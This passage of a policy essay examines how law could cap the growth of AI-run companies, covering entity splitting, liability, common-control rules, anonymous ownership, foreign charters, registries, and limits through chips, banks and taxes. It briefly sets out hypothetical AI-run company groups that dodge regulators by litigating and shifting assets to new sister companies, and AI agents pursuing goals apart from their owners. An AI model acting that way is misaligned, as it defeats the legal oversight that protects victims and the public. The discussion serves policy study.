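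To split their business among separate companies, Standard Oil's owners had to register each one, give it accounts and directors, and appoint trustees to hold the group together. AI agents could keep the books of 1,000 companies and coordinate them for very little money. A state might notice 1,000 applications from the same owner if it approved each one separately, as Delaware's draft proposes, but a state with ordinary registration would have no reason to look for them.

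Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a related argument about liability, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can divide a business among many entities with little capital each, and rules that set minimum capital for each entity become ineffective. Suppose a delivery business with $1 million of assets causes an accident with $1 million in damages. If its owner had split it into ten equal companies, the victim could normally collect only the $100,000 held by the company responsible.

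Zucca also warns that many of these companies may run on the same AI model, so a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once. Insurance works when only a few customers have accidents at the same time, which would not be the case with a shared defect. Zucca would therefore make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using the models could not pay. For comparison, firms that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk.

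### Counting companies under common control

Zucca would also add up liability across companies under common control, and a legislature could apply a size cap the same way. The owner's 1,000 companies would then count as one company with $1 billion, a thousand times the limit. American tax law already groups companies this way to prevent an owner from claiming a small company's tax benefits repeatedly. A parent company and its subsidiaries generally count as a group when the ownership is at least 80%.

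This rule requires the regulator to know not just what each company owns, but also who controls every company, including foreign ones, and whether the same assets are counted twice. If a holding company's only asset is a subsidiary worth $1 million, the group has $1 million in assets, not $2 million.

Control is harder to measure than ownership. In one of LoPucki's examples, an investor owns 51% of a private equity firm, which owns 40% of a public company. The investor's stake in the public company is 51% of 40%, or 20.4%. But the investor decides how the firm votes its whole 40%, which may be enough to control the public company if the other shares are spread among many holders.

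Someone can even control a company without owning shares, by buying a contract under which a bank pays whatever the shares are later worth. The bank usually buys the shares to cover that payment and may vote them as its customer asks.

AI agents would also make it harder to tell who controls a company. A thousand companies with different owners might all use the same model, and that alone would be no reason to treat them as one business. But if a single agent coordinated all their decisions, a list of owners would no longer show who was in control. The regulator would need to know what instructions the agent had and who gave them.

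### Hidden owners and foreign charters

LoPucki doubts that governments can find out who controls the companies they charter. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. LoPucki also had a Delaware corporation with no directors. Delaware accepted its annual payment for 2016 and still listed it in good standing in August 2017.

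LoPucki thought reform unlikely and cited an estimate that a bill to make American companies disclose their real owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs*.

Even if a regulator knew every owner, a company could move its registration abroad. LoPucki examined the laws of eight foreign jurisdictions and found that all but China and Japan gave companies a way to move both in and out. LoPucki concludes that rules against companies controlled by algorithms can't work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts them, and that competition for charter fees makes such wide adoption almost impossible.

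This conclusion is too strong for a size cap. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions for foreign companies that do business there. Governments have mostly chosen not to use these powers to control how foreign companies organise themselves. A firm that registers elsewhere still needs its data centre, its warehouses and its customers. LoPucki was also writing about companies that no human controls, but the worry about growth involves human owners, whose home countries can tax them or enforce a cap against them.

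Treaties can limit this power. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark, even though the owners had incorporated in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. Under that ruling, a single EU country would struggle to impose its own cap on companies from other EU countries, though the EU could adopt one.

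### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against letting AI systems hold rights through companies. They imagine thousands of AI-run companies that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. Markovic explains that when regulators pursue one company, the group files court challenges and moves whatever assets it can to existing or new sister companies.

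*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents AI-run corporations as less of a concern because governments can dissolve any corporation they create. But dissolving a company does not necessarily end the business behind it. The sugar trust's business survived the dissolution of North River, and a group that could form new companies in minutes would recover much faster.

Hoel and Aguirre's scenario is less alarming because copying an AI agent doesn't increase its wealth. Arbel and colleagues point out that a new copy brings no money with it, so the original has to share what it has. Spreading $1 billion across copies can still make it harder to find or seize.

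Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Like Harari, they want someone who could go to prison, because a fine may cost a company less than it gains by breaking a rule. If breaking a rule earns $2 million and carries a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $1 million, so the company still gains $1 million on average.

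Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm on its own.

Markovic writes that Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. This is a serious gap, because people already sell a similar service. LoPucki cites records from four tax havens that list two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each.

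A law could let each person be responsible for at most ten companies, so the owner of 1,000 companies would need 100 people. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of the assets. That is ten times the registration cost, and the owner would pay it every year, but a group earning 10% could easily afford it.

Even perfect enforcement of this rule would not address the concern about growth, because an owner who openly controls an obedient AI agent and accepts responsibility for it would satisfy the rule and could keep growing.

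### Designs for a more governable company

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AI agents would run. A public registry would name its owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the registry recorded it. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate that identified the company.

The registry could also list what each agent may do. It might let an agent trade in one kind of asset but not another, commit the company to no more than $10,000, or act only until a certain date. The other party's software could check these permissions in less than a second, and a deal outside them would fail, like a card payment over the limit.

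This would fix the worst fault of the old purpose clause. Riche had to go to court to find out whether his contract was within the Ashbury company's objects, but under this system he would have known before he signed. But the permissions would not automatically limit growth. The company would normally set them itself, and a $10,000 limit on each deal does not limit the number of deals, so a legislature that wanted to restrict growth would have to add limits of its own.

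The list of owners would be more useful for a size cap, since a regulator could use it to add up the companies each person owns. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthy behaviour. They think registration would have to be compulsory, because a money launderer and a customer with something to hide would both prefer an unregistered agent. Businesses that failed to check an agent's credentials might share liability for the harm the agent caused.

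*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises an objection to making machines legal persons that also applies to AI-run firms. If a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell accident victims to claim from the car, which might own nothing. An algorithmic corporation could hold property, but victims would be compensated only if it had enough property or was insured.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued elsewhere that giving AI systems some rights could make people safer. *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that an AI agent has less to gain from breaking the law if it has a lawful way to acquire property and pursue its goals. Hoel and Aguirre instead expect that AI systems would use almost any rights to press for more.

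The two sides disagree about agents whose goals differ from their owners', so neither addresses the worry about obedient agents. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also fit badly with a strict cap on size, because the chance to accumulate property is supposed to keep the agents law-abiding, and a cap would reduce that chance.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes putting AI systems in operating companies, each with a limited purpose, under a holding company that people control. A trial using EU limited companies is in development. Those people could close one operating company without closing the rest, which would make mistakes easier to reverse. But the structure does not by itself limit how many operating companies the group can have, and New Jersey's holding companies grew very large by acquiring subsidiaries.

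### Ordinary companies that use AI

Suppose a company has three human directors who meet for an hour a week and approve whatever its AI agents recommend. The agents choose the products, set the prices and negotiate the contracts. Legally, humans manage this company, so a cap on companies with AI managers would not apply to it, even though it could grow as fast as those companies.

Human directors can have little power even when the law requires them. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, but LoPucki notes that an owner could appoint two companies as additional directors to outvote that person.

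Legislators could try to define an AI-run firm by how much of the work AI does, but the line would be hard to draw. For example, a manager who approves 500 payments a day on an agent's advice exercises some judgment but does not make 500 separate decisions. Capping the size of all companies would avoid this problem, but the cap would also apply to carmakers, supermarkets and banks. These companies would fight it, and their customers would lose any savings that came from the companies' size.

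### The purposes AI developers chose for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, a form whose charter must name a benefit to the public. Directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and those of other people the company affects. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

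These purposes are too broad to limit growth. A director could argue that almost any expansion helps the company carry out its mission, and both companies have raised many billions of dollars since adopting theirs. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares between them. Since 2020, shareholders with an ordinary majority of the shares have also been able to vote to give up the public benefit.

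In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to the non-profit that controlled it. The company replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, when it wanted to raise much more money. The cap limited investors' returns rather than the company's size, but it came closer to addressing the worry about growth than anything in the present charter.

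Outsiders did have some influence over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had begun as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, and they obtained conditions before the restructuring went ahead. One condition requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

Anthropic gave the right to choose a majority of its board over time to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Both companies' arrangements may affect how their directors treat safety, but they are poor evidence that a firm will keep a limit on its own growth once the limit becomes expensive.

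### Chips, bank accounts and market access

A government could instead attach limits to things that an AI-run firm needs wherever its charter comes from.

| Limit attached to | Who would check | Would splitting help the firm? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Company registry | Yes, unless the rule adds up companies under common control | Foreign charters |
| Chips | Chip makers and data centres | Yes, if it could rent under many names | Wealth held in land, shares or cash |
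| Bank accounts | Banks | Yes, if banks did not identify the real owner | Careless banks and digital currencies |
| Market access | Regulators and courts where the firm does business | Yes, unless they know who controls it | The cost of excluding a useful firm |
| A flat tax on assets | Tax authority | No | Valuing assets and finding those held abroad |

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few companies make, and most of these chips sit in large data centres that are hard to hide. A limit on computing power could slow an AI-run firm's work, but it would not stop the owner from putting the profits into land. Arbel and colleagues think that registration would help here too, because sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers whom they could sue.

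Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, update its rules so that banks could refuse companies with no responsible human. There is some evidence that banks check customers more carefully than the firms that set up companies. The researcher J.C. Sharman asked 54 such firms for a company and a bank account without giving certified proof of identity. Seventeen agreed to form the company, but only two of them also offered an anonymous account. Still, one of Sharman's companies got an account at one of the five largest American banks with a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address.

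A large country has more power to impose a cap than a small one, because few firms would give up its customers to avoid the cap. The country would still have to be willing to lose the goods and jobs of a firm that refused, and most American states became unwilling to do that in the trust era.

Taxing assets would address the worry about growth most directly. In the first example, a yearly tax of about 6.4% on the group's assets would cut its growth from 10% to 3%, the same as everyone else's. Arbel and colleagues propose taxing algorithmic corporations and giving some of the money either to people who lose their jobs to AI or to everyone.

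Splitting would not reduce a flat tax, because 1,000 companies with $1 million each would together owe the same as one company with $1 billion. But if the law exempted the first $1 million of each company's assets, the owner could split the business into 1,000 companies and pay nothing. Any exemption would have to apply to the owner's combined assets, so the tax authority would again need to know who owned each company.
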